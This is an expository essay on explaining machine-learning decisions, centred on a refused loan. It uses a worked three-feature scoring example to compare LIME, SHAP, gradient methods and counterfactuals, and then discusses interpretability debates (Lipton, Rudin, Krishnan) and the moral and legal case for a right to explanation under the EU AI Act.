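# Explaining machine-learning decisions: what the law and ethics require, and how explanations are measured

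## A refused loan and the methods used to explain it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that develops methods for showing people how automated systems reach their outputs. Much of it concerns systems that help decide whether a bank lends to someone, an employer interviews them, or an agency pays them a benefit. Laws in several places entitle people to reasons for such decisions, and lenders in particular have adopted XAI methods to help produce those reasons.

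These systems use a model, a function that a computer has learned from past cases. The model takes facts about a new case, called features, and returns a number, called the score. In lending, the score is often an estimate of how likely the applicant is to default. The lender compares the score with a threshold and approves or refuses the loan. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) distinguishes the score from the decision, since a lender may accept an applicant with a fairly high chance of default if the interest rate is high enough.

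Suppose a lender scores people on three yes-or-no features: high income (I), low debt (D) and a clean payment history (H), each counted as 1 or 0. Its model is

score = 20 + 30·I + 10·D + 20·I·H

and it approves anyone who reaches 60. High income adds 30 points and low debt adds 10. A clean history adds 20, but only for people who also have a high income. An applicant with a modest income, low debt and some missed payments (I=0, D=1, H=0) scores 30, and the lender refuses her. With three such features there are only eight possible applications.

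| High income | Low debt | Clean history | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 (the applicant) | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 30 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 70 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 60 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 80 | approve |

The product I·H is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The methods described below explain this model differently because of this interaction, and would give much the same explanation without it.

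Anyone who has the formula can explain the refusal by arithmetic, so the model counts as interpretable, though researchers disagree about exactly which models that label covers. Many models in use are far more complex. A random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees, and a single prediction from a neural network can involve millions of multiplications. People call such a model a black box. They also use the term for a simple formula that its owner keeps secret, so the lender's three-term sum is a black box to the applicant, who sees only a letter of refusal.

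Molnar (2025), in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, distinguishes models that are interpretable by design from models that are explained after training. A lender can train only kinds of model that people can read, such as a logistic regression or a short decision tree. Or it can train whatever predicts best and then apply a separate method to explain it, which gives a post-hoc explanation. Some post-hoc methods are model-agnostic, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs, while others need access to its internals. Molnar also separates local explanations, which concern one decision, from global ones, which describe how the model behaves across a whole dataset. The refused applicant wants a local explanation, and a regulator who suspects the lender of treating some group unfairly will probably want a global one as well.

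Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, found more than 100 explanation algorithms across 30 surveys of the field, though about 82% of them appeared in fewer than five surveys. Two post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, dominate in research on credit scoring, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025).

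### Surrogate models and LIME

A surrogate model is a simple model trained to imitate a complicated one. The idea goes back at least to Craven and Shavlik in 1996, whose work *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) cites as an early case of learning a readable model from a black box's predictions. The method in the Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models*, written for insurers, is to train the black box, run it on a new dataset and record its predictions, and then train an interpretable model on that dataset to predict the black box's outputs instead of the real outcomes. The Alan Turing Institute's *Surrogate Models* calls a surrogate global if it imitates the model's entire behaviour and local if it imitates the model's behaviour around a single case.

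The loan model is small enough that one can fit a surrogate to it by hand. Ordinary least squares, with all eight applications weighted equally and no interaction term, gives 15 + 40·I + 10·D + 10·H. This surrogate reproduces all eight of the lender's decisions and misses each score by only 5 points, but it is wrong about the applicant. It values a clean history at 10 points for everybody, because the fit averages a 20-point bonus for people with high incomes and no bonus for people without. The applicant does not have a high income, so a clean history is worth nothing to her under the lender's model.

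LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, deals with this by fitting the simple model near one case only. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the case that needs explaining and make many altered copies of it. They run the black box on every copy, weight each result by how close the copy is to the original, and fit a simple model to the weighted results. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

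L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, π is the measure of closeness, L is the error g makes in imitating f near the case, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Usually g is a linear formula with a small number of features, and its coefficients are the explanation.

The copies closest to the applicant's own application are the three that differ from it in one respect. If LIME gives weight to almost nothing else, the coefficients are close to 30 for income, 10 for debt and 0 for history, which accurately describes her position. If the neighbourhood widens until all eight applications count about equally, the coefficients approach 40, 10 and 10, and LIME becomes the global surrogate. Whoever sets the width therefore influences whether payment history appears in the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that where a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be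 no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and showing that figure to the user.

### SHAP and the Shapley value

SHAP is a feature attribution method, which means it gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. It is based on a method from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat the features as the players and the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score as the payout.

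Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values* gives the most helpful picture of the calculation. The features enter a room in random order, each one changes the prediction as it comes in, and a feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders. Written out, the value φ of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and n is the number of features. The second bracket is the change that i makes when the features in S are already in the room. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly those features arrive before i.

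A model usually cannot produce a score with some of its inputs missing, so v(S) still has to be defined. One way is to pick a reference case and let v(S) be the model's score for a composite application, which has the applicant's values for the features in S and the reference values for the rest. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call this Baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*.

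Suppose the reference applicant is favourable on all three features, (1,1,1), and scores 80. The refused applicant scores 30, which leaves a difference of 50 points to explain. Her debt is as low as the reference applicant's, so debt never changes the score and its value is 0. The 50 points are therefore split between income and history, and the split depends on which of the two is changed first.

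- If income drops first, the score falls from 80 to 30, a change of −50. History then worsens and the score stays at 30, a change of 0.
- If history worsens first, the score falls from 80 to 60, a change of −20. Income then drops and the score falls from 60 to 30, a change of −30.

Each sequence occurs in half of the possible orders. Income's contribution is therefore the average of −50 and −30, which is −40, and history's is the average of 0 and −20, which is −10. The formula gives the same result. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two, so history's contribution is −20 × (1/3 + 1/6) = −10. The contributions account for the full change from 80 to 30, since 80 − 40 − 10 + 0 = 30.

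Lundberg and Lee base their case for SHAP on that balance and two other properties. The contributions must add up to the score, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes as much as before or more. They show that only one additive attribution, the Shapley value, has all three properties. They also show that LIME's weighted regression produces Shapley values if a particular formula replaces its closeness weights, which LIME's inventors chose by rule of thumb. Software uses this method to approximate SHAP for models with many features, where running through every subset would take too long.

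Shapley values are unique only once someone has decided what an absent feature means. Sundararajan and Najmi list several ways of deciding this, find that they give very different results, and conclude that the uniqueness theorem loses its meaning in practice. In the loan example, if the applicant is compared with someone who was only just approved, (1,1,0) with a score of 60, income gets −30, and history and debt get 0. Another common choice is to use many reference cases. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that this is the same as calculating the values against each case separately and averaging them. With all eight applications as references, the average score is 45, and the applicant's values are −17.5 for income, −2.5 for history and +5 for debt. Her low debt now counts in her favour. These sets of values are all correct, but they compare her with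 different people, so a SHAP chart that leaves out the reference is hard to read.

Lenders still use SHAP. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) describes it as widely adopted in credit risk and anti-money-laundering work, where staff use it to see why a score rose or fell.

### Gradient heatmaps

When the input is an image, a list of each pixel's contribution is useless, so the usual explanation is a picture. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, use one backward pass through the network to calculate the gradient of the score with respect to every pixel, that is, how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. They draw larger gradients as brighter pixels, so the bright areas of the resulting saliency map show where a small change would move the score most. These maps tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM, as *Introduction to Computer Vision*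 (2026) describes it, instead uses one of the network's later layers, which holds a set of coarse maps of patterns in the image. It weights each map by its average gradient, adds them up and keeps the positive part. The resulting heatmap is blurrier but more closely tied to the class in question.

The same arithmetic applies to a loan application as to an image if the three features can vary smoothly between 0 and 1. At the applicant's position, the gradient is 30 for income, 10 for debt and 0 for history, the same values that LIME gives with a narrow neighbourhood. A gradient measures only the slope at that point, so it can miss a feature that fully determined the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2 the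 gradient is zero, although the input is the sole cause of the output.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the actual input. Along the line from (1,1,1) to the applicant, it gives −40, −10 and 0, the same as the Shapley values. The two methods can also disagree. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either answer seems somewhat subjective.

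### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have led to a different decision, rather than dividing up the score. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a person whom a lender rejects on an income of £30,000 but would have accepted on £45,000. By their definition, every other variable stays the same and the change is ideally as small as possible, which they call the "closest possible world". They want the explanation to help the person understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change next time. A lender can provide all this without revealing how its model works, which is much of the proposal's appeal to companies with trade secrets.

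The refused applicant has one such explanation, her income. If her income were high and nothing else changed, she would score 60 and the lender would approve the loan. A clean history alone would leave her score at 30. Changing both would raise it to 80, but Fernández-Loría and colleagues would not count that as an explanation, because they require that no smaller part of the change be enough by itself, and the change in income is.

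SHAP attributes 10 of the applicant's 50 missing points to her payment history, but correcting that history alone would not raise her score, so she would still be refused the loan. The 10 points come entirely from orders in which history worsens while income is still high, so they reflect how much missed payments lower a high earner's score. The income figure is no better as a forecast, because SHAP attributes 40 points to income but a high income alone would raise her score by only 30. Molnar warns in his chapter that Shapley values cannot support a statement about how much a credit score would rise if a person earned a certain amount more.

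Fernández-Loría and colleagues give a more extreme example. Their model has three features and a score of 22, and the system acts on any score of 1 or more. One feature has the largest Shapley value, 10 compared with 6 for each of the others, but it has no effect on the decision because it raises the score only when the score has already passed the threshold. SHAP explains scores, so they see the problem as using it to explain decisions, not as a defect in the method.

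Counterfactuals have their own weakness, because a single decision can have several of them. A different applicant with nothing in her favour, (0,0,0), has a score of 20. She would get the loan with a high income and low debt, or with a high income and a clean history. Neither answer is the correct one, so somebody has to choose which to tell her. A counterfactual can also be valid but unhelpful, as when a warning system tells a man that he would not be at high risk of a heart attack if he were a woman. Fernández-Loría and colleagues propose assigning a penalty to each change so that the search finds useful explanations first.

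### What the applicant can ask

The refused applicant's explanations are all correct calculations, but the surrogate or the SHAP values could still mislead a reader into believing that a clean history would have improved her score. Researchers study how to test whether an explanation describes the model faithfully, and some of their results are discouraging. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for moderately rich models, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves, including when the purpose is to advise someone on how to get a different decision. They found that choosing a specific question and running the model repeatedly to answer it can work better. The table of eight applications uses this method, though few real models have a table that short.

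Even an accurate explanation, such as "earn more", may not help an applicant if she has no way to act on it. Advice that she can follow may also go out of date while she follows it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old whose bank tells her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She saves for two years and applies again at 34. The counterfactual assumed that her age would stay the same, so a sufficiently complicated model might refuse her again.

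Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act entitles people affected by certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A lender could send the applicant a chart showing −40 for income and −10 for payment history, or a sentence saying that she would have got the loan with a high income, and claim to have complied in either case. Because the chart also lists her payment history, it might lead her to spend a year repairing her payment record.

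## Interpretable models and explained models

The lender could also send the applicant its formula, and she could check her own score. A lender that uses a neural network has no such formula and must rely on a post-hoc explanation. Researchers disagree about how much this disadvantages its applicants, partly because they define "interpretable" and "explanation" differently.

### Definitions

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers often called a model interpretable without defining the word, and that they had different things in mind. He sorts the meanings into two groups. Transparency concerns how the model works. Post-hoc interpretability concerns what else people can learn from a model, even if its workings stay hidden, for instance from a saliency map or a list of similar past cases. He then divides transparency by the part of the system that a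 person understands:

- Simulatability applies to the whole model. A person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability applies to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency applies to the training. People understand how the learning algorithm behaves, as with linear models, where they can prove that it will settle on a single solution.

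The loan formula is simulatable, and it is decomposable because "30 points for a high income" makes sense on its own. Whether it has algorithmic transparency depends on how the lender arrived at the numbers. Lipton points out that humans have none of these properties. Nobody can trace the calculations in a loan officer's brain, and the reasons the officer gives are post-hoc explanations.

Later surveys use the same terms slightly differently. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) counts a model as algorithmically transparent if people understand how it produces an output, a definition that does not involve training. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) adds that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent, a claim that Lipton does not make.

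Doshi-Velez and Kim, in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), define interpretability as being able to explain something to people, or present it to them, in terms they can understand. This definition covers both the formula and the post-hoc explanation. Because it makes interpretability depend on the reader, they want researchers to test for it, ideally with people doing real tasks. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, judge an interpretation by the model's predictive accuracy, how accurately the interpretation describes what the model learned (descriptive accuracy), and how relevant it is to the people who will use it. A SHAP chart might describe a model accurately but be of little relevance to someone who wants to know how to get a loan.

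People also use "explanation" both for a procedure and for its result. The *XAI Handbook* (Palacio and colleagues, 2021) gives these separate terms, which *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) adopts in its review of explanation metrics. The explanandum is the thing to explain, here the refusal. The explanation is the process, such as running SHAP. The explanans is what the process produces, such as the applicant's SHAP chart. Interpretation comes afterwards, when the reader gives the chart a meaning. If the applicant concludes from a correctly computed chart that repairing her payment history would have got her the loan, the mistake is in her interpretation. Article 86 of the AI Act uses "explanation" in its everyday sense, for what the Handbook calls the explanans.

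Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviews research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. It concludes that explanations are contrastive, meaning that someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else. The applicant's income explains why the lender refused her instead of approving her, but the scoring model cannot explain why the lender refused her outright instead of offering a smaller loan. Explanations are also selected, in that people pick one or two causes from many, and social, in that the explainer adapts them to what the listener already seems to know. Miller adds that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities, so telling the applicant that applicants like her often default will probably not satisfy her.

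*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) draws on the same research to argue that the field should develop interactive methods that let people question and contest decisions. The law may require less. Sovrano and colleagues define an explanation as an answer that helps somebody understand, but note that a legal explanation may address the "average" customer and need not suit each person's state of mind.

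Miller's account is hard to reconcile with the demand for a complete description of the model, because an explanation that selects one or two causes deliberately leaves out most of the model.

### Hard cases

A credit model might add up a thousand features, each multiplied by its own weight. It is linear, its training is well understood, and each weight has a meaning if the features do. A person could do the thousand multiplications, but nobody could keep the whole calculation in their head. Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable in itself, and that a large enough linear model may be less transparent than a small neural network. A linear model's weights also need careful interpretation. In his example of a flu-risk model, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy. The thousand-feature model still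 has one large advantage over a neural network, which is that the lender can work out exactly how any change would affect any applicant's score, and then select the few facts that matter to that applicant.

A very deep decision tree, by contrast, can have a readable local explanation but no readable global one. A tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have 2²⁰, or about a million, endpoints, too many for a regulator to read, but each applicant's path includes only 20 questions. Lipton therefore suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed to reach a single prediction.

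The opposite problem arises when a short rule uses opaque features. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose "stability index" is below 0.62, and the index comes from a data broker that does not publish its method. The rule is easy to apply, so it is simulatable in the arithmetical sense, but it is not decomposable, and it does not explain the refusal to the applicant. It is also a counterexample to the claim that simulatable models are always decomposable, unless simulating a model includes understanding its inputs.

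Whether a surrogate is an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation depends on which model made the decision. The global surrogate for the loan model is as easy to read as the lender's own formula, and it would be an interpretable model if the lender used it to decide. Because it only describes the lender's formula, it is a post-hoc explanation, and it is wrong about payment history. Sovrano and colleagues apply this rule in their survey of methods, which includes decision trees only when they imitate another model.

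A newer kind of model is harder to classify. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes a system that uses a tabular foundation model, a large neural network that predicts from a table of labelled examples without further training. The network picks out past cases similar to the new one, and the system then fits a linear formula for the new case alone. The formula produces the score, so its terms add up to the score exactly, and Eisenberg and colleagues call the system interpretable by design. They also warn that a feature with a coefficient of zero may still have affected the result by influencing which past cases the network picked. A high income might add 30 points to one applicant's score and 12 to another's, and the formulas would not show why. The last step is simulatable, but the parameters lack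 the intuitive meaning that decomposability requires.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks that researchers have put their effort into the wrong problem. She does not offer a single definition of an interpretable model. Usually, she writes, it is one whose form is limited so that it is useful to someone or fits what experts know about the subject, for instance by using few features or by never lowering a score when income rises. Her argument has three premises:

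1. A post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to a black box.
2. On tabular data, meaning data arranged in rows and columns with meaningful features, interpretable models are often just as accurate.
3. In high-stakes decisions, a flawed or misunderstood model costs more than the extra work of building a readable one.

She concludes that people who make high-stakes decisions about parole, medical treatment or credit should use interpretable models.

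Rudin supports the first premise by arguing that an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be the same function, so the black box would be unnecessary. An explanation that matches it in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are. Even an explanation with the right outputs may give the wrong reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in that model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, since age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern. The loan surrogate has the same fault on a small scale.

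The premise holds for explanations that are meant to replace the model, which is how Rudin defines the word. Other explanations are narrower. "With a high income and nothing else changed, you would have got the loan" is completely true of the lender's model, although it leaves most of the model out. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare post-hoc explanations to statistics such as an average, which summarises a dataset but cannot reproduce it. They ask whether an explanation answers a clear question. They think counterfactual explanations do and most feature attributions do not, because the various attribution methods are all meant to show which features were important but give very different answers. This defends counterfactuals against Rudin but supports her distrust of feature attributions, which lenders use most.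 Rudin would prefer to call such outputs "summaries of predictions". She rejects counterfactuals for high-stakes use on another ground, that the smallest change in the data may not be the smallest change for a particular person.

Rudin supports the third premise mostly with cases of harm. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to consider that themselves, though many may not know this. The score also uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, independently of each other, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. When a black box goes wrong, engineers have to check both the model and its explanation. But part of this evidence concerns secrecy more than complexity. Rudin says COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it, so disclosure would solve much of the problem in that case without a new model.

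### How accurate interpretable models are

Rudin's best-known evidence for the accuracy premise also comes from COMPAS. An algorithm named CORELS produced a three-rule model that predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. Courts therefore gained little accuracy from a secret score with 130 factors, but experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison does not test the rules against a strong machine-learning model. Rudin also describes work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data.

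Most of the larger comparisons that followed use generalised additive models (GAMs). A GAM gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values, so a lender can plot how the score changes with income and read off the points. For the three yes-or-no features of the loan example, an ordinary GAM can do no better than the linear surrogate because it cannot express the interaction between income and payment history. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM built from many small decision trees, can include selected pairs of features and could reproduce the lender's formula exactly.

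Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven generalized additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They found "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. This means that black-box models are not always more accurate than interpretable ones, but it doesn't establish how often they are or by how much.

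*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) gives a less favourable picture. It compares 16 types of model on 51 datasets and ranks them by Elo, the rating system used in chess, with a basic random forest fixed at 1000. The best black box, a neural network, reached 1569 after tuning and combining several versions. With the same treatment, the EBM reached 1292 and linear models 919. The 277-point gap means that the neural network should beat the EBM on about 83% of datasets. Elo ignores the size of each win, so the paper also compares each model's error with the lowest error on each dataset. The lowest error was on average 14.4% below the EBM's, 6.4% below the neural network's and 30.6% below the linear model's. The EBM still did better than a random forest with the same tuning, so a lender that uses a random forest for its accuracy may be mistaken.

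Eisenberg and colleagues report accuracy on four collections of classification tasks, including a reduced version of TabArena. The figures below are the average percentage of cases each model classified correctly.

| Model | Type | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | foundation model | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
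| EBM | interpretable | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression | interpretable | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

The EBM is 2 percentage points behind CatBoost, a standard black box, on one collection, about 1 point behind on another, and almost level on the other two. Logistic regression, which Rudin says often does as well as complex models, is 4.4 to 8.5 points behind CatBoost. The foundation model beats the EBM by 1.4 to 5.1 points. Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 rows of training data, which is few for a bank, and Erickson and colleagues found that foundation models do best on small datasets. The gap may therefore be different for a large lender.

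These benchmarks do not fully test Rudin's claim. She compares models after an analyst has prepared the data and improved it using what they learn from each model, whereas benchmarks use datasets as they are. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that better features could change their rankings. Rudin's argument is a fair defence of logistic regression, but it is difficult to test because the result depends on the analyst's skill and a black box can also benefit from cleaner data.

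*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) takes the opposite side on similar figures. Its black box had an AUC of 0.917 and its GAM had 0.900. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so the black box would correctly order about 17 more pairs in every thousand. The paper builds predictors from the explanations and finds that they come close to the black box. It argues that a user can therefore keep the extra accuracy and lose little of what the GAM would have shown. But its test measures how well an explanation reproduces predictions, and the COMPAS dispute showed that an explanation can do that and still give the wrong reasons.

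In lending, *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) describes logistic regression as the traditional choice, though some users have moved to tree ensembles because they predict better. Newer evidence suggests that a lender could get most of that improvement from an EBM. Whether the remaining percentage point or two justifies a black box depends on how much harm mistakes do and who suffers it. Lenders lose money on defaults, but applicants are also harmed when they are refused credit and nobody can check the decision.

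### Images, text and the cost of building models

The accuracy premise is much weaker outside tabular data. A GAM for photographs would need a curve for every pixel, and a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages on images and that interpretability is harder to define there, but she maintains that designers can still build in some interpretability without losing accuracy, for example with models that reason from similar cases. She sharply criticises saliency maps because they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same for one picture of a dog. Yet imperfect explanations can evidently be good enough for finding faults. Rudin mentions a medical network that had learned to recognise the word "portable" on X-ray images,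 which indicated the type of machine, and says that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed the mistake.

Text poses the same difficulty, since a word's meaning depends on the words around it, and no readable model can do what a large language model does. A large language model can write out reasons for its answers, but the same network produces those reasons. One alternative is to turn the text into a few meaningful features first. Rudin's team did this with repair tickets from the New York power grid, and their most accurate models were simple. But if a language model does the conversion, the lender may end up with a short rule whose features nobody can check. Lipton saw a similar trade-off in medical data, where linear models came close to neural networks only when they used heavily engineered features that were no longer intuitive.

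Interpretable models also cost more to build. CORELS, for instance, looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ · number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. At λ = 0.01, a rule earns its place only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. The number of possible lists is so large that checking them all could take longer than the age of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them and found the best list for Broward County in under a minute. Rudin's team has been extending the approach to other models, such as optimal decision trees, but she says that much work remains on further types. Many organisations also have no analysts who can build interpretable models. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on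 216 datasets and found that those that optimise for a simple structure take much longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". For classification tasks, which include most lending decisions, they found no stable ranking of the methods and no reliable way to predict from the data which would do best.

Rudin answers that extra analyst time costs little compared with the harm of a bad high-stakes decision. However, the company pays for the analysts, while the harm often falls on somebody else. Companies also profit from selling secret models, and she sees no solution to that except regulation. She proposes forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. The weaker rule fits the evidence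 better, because how much accuracy an interpretable model loses varies between datasets, and a lender has to train both kinds of model to measure it.

### Krishnan's objection

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan rejects the assumption, shared by Rudin and the developers of post-hoc methods, that black boxes are a problem because people cannot interpret them. She argues first that "interpretable" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a technique has achieved interpretability. She then argues that interpretability is usually a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. There may be other ways to achieve these aims, so researchers who treat interpretability as the goal mistake one possible solution for the problem.

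Her second argument works well for some of the questions in the loan example. A regulator who suspects discrimination can compare the lender's approvals and errors across groups without knowing how the model works. Reading the formula might not help, because a formula that doesn't include race can still disadvantage people of one race through features correlated with race. The formula shows that a high income earns 30 points, but not whether it should. To justify the decision, the lender needs evidence that the scores predict default and an argument that using income this way is fair.

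Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher respond to the charge of vagueness in *What Is Interpretability?* (2021). They argue that ordinary philosophical accounts of explanation apply to neural networks as they do to anything else, and they define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Lipton's advice also partly answers the charge. He asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to say in which sense, and the narrower terms are clear enough for us to say exactly what is wrong with a deep tree or an obscure rule.

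A more serious difficulty for Krishnan is that people can test directly only for problems they have thought of. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This matched the data, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. A test on more patients from the same records would have confirmed the pattern, and a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given patients with asthma less care. Somebody had to see what the model had learned and know enough medicine to object. Until then, the hospital would have had no reason to run the kind of direct test Krishnan would recommend.

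Her argument also assumes that the reasons for a decision are valuable only for what people can do with them. An applicant who does not expect a higher income or suspect discrimination may still think that a lender owes her its reasons for turning her down.

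## Why a person may be owed an explanation

Whether the lender owes the applicant its reasons depends partly on what she is asking for. *Explaining Explanations in AI* observes that people who build a system want to know whether it works as intended, while a person affected by its decisions is more likely to ask "Am I being treated fairly?" or what she could do differently next time. Jongepier and Keymolen note in *Explanation and agency* that researchers have written a great deal about what explanations are and how to build them into systems, but much less about why anyone should have a right to one.

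### Cause, reason and justification

Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* distinguishes three kinds of explanation that a person who asks "Why did you refuse me?" might want. A causal explanation gives whatever produced the outcome. An intentional explanation gives the considerations that the decision-maker took to count in favour of the decision. A normative explanation, or justification, gives considerations that actually count in its favour. If someone is too ill to collect a friend from the airport, the illness causes them not to go, but it isn't a reason they acted on.

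The lender refused the loan because the applicant's low income gave her a score of 30 and the threshold was 60. The threshold is as much a cause as her income, since she would have got the loan if the threshold were 30. SHAP and counterfactual explanations leave out the threshold because it is not one of her features.

The lender's reason is harder to find. A formula has no motives, so the reason must come from the people who chose the formula and the threshold. They may have set the threshold at 60 because they expect to lose money on anyone below it, or because the lender is short of funds and wants to make fewer loans this year. The applicant's score and her SHAP values would be the same in both cases.

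The lender can also fully explain what caused a decision without justifying it. Suppose a modest earner who has never missed a payment asks why the lender's formula ignores her payment record. Perhaps modest earners with clean records default as often as those without. Perhaps the lender used to reject nearly all modest earners, so its data included too few of them to show any difference. Or perhaps an employee accidentally deleted modest earners' payment records before training. Every method described so far would give her the same explanation in all three cases, but the lender has a good reason for the rule only in the first.

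According to Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, most research on explainable AI is meant to help people assess whether an automated decision is justified. If so, the standard methods give people only part of what they need to make that assessment.

### The argument from informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh offers a detailed argument for a moral right to explanation. She follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. Such a limit is a right if it protects an important and widespread interest against a threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and costs no more than people can reasonably be asked to bear. Her argument has four premises:

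1. People who cannot avoid an institution that has power over them have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy.
2. Opaque decision-making threatens that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information.
4. Decision-makers can provide suitable explanations at a tolerable cost.

Vredenburgh uses the term "informed self-advocacy" for the abilities to have a say in the rules, plan one's behaviour around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Her example of someone without these abilities is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what crime he is supposed to have committed. She applies her argument to human bureaucracies as well as algorithms.

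Vredenburgh argues that the first premise covers lenders even though nobody has to apply for a loan. In her view, an institution is effectively non-voluntary if it distributes goods that people need for a fair chance in life, and she includes credit on fair terms among them. She accepts that the interest is stronger where people on low incomes need loans to get an education, and weaker where the government requires banks to use several different scoring models, because an applicant rejected under one model may do better under another.

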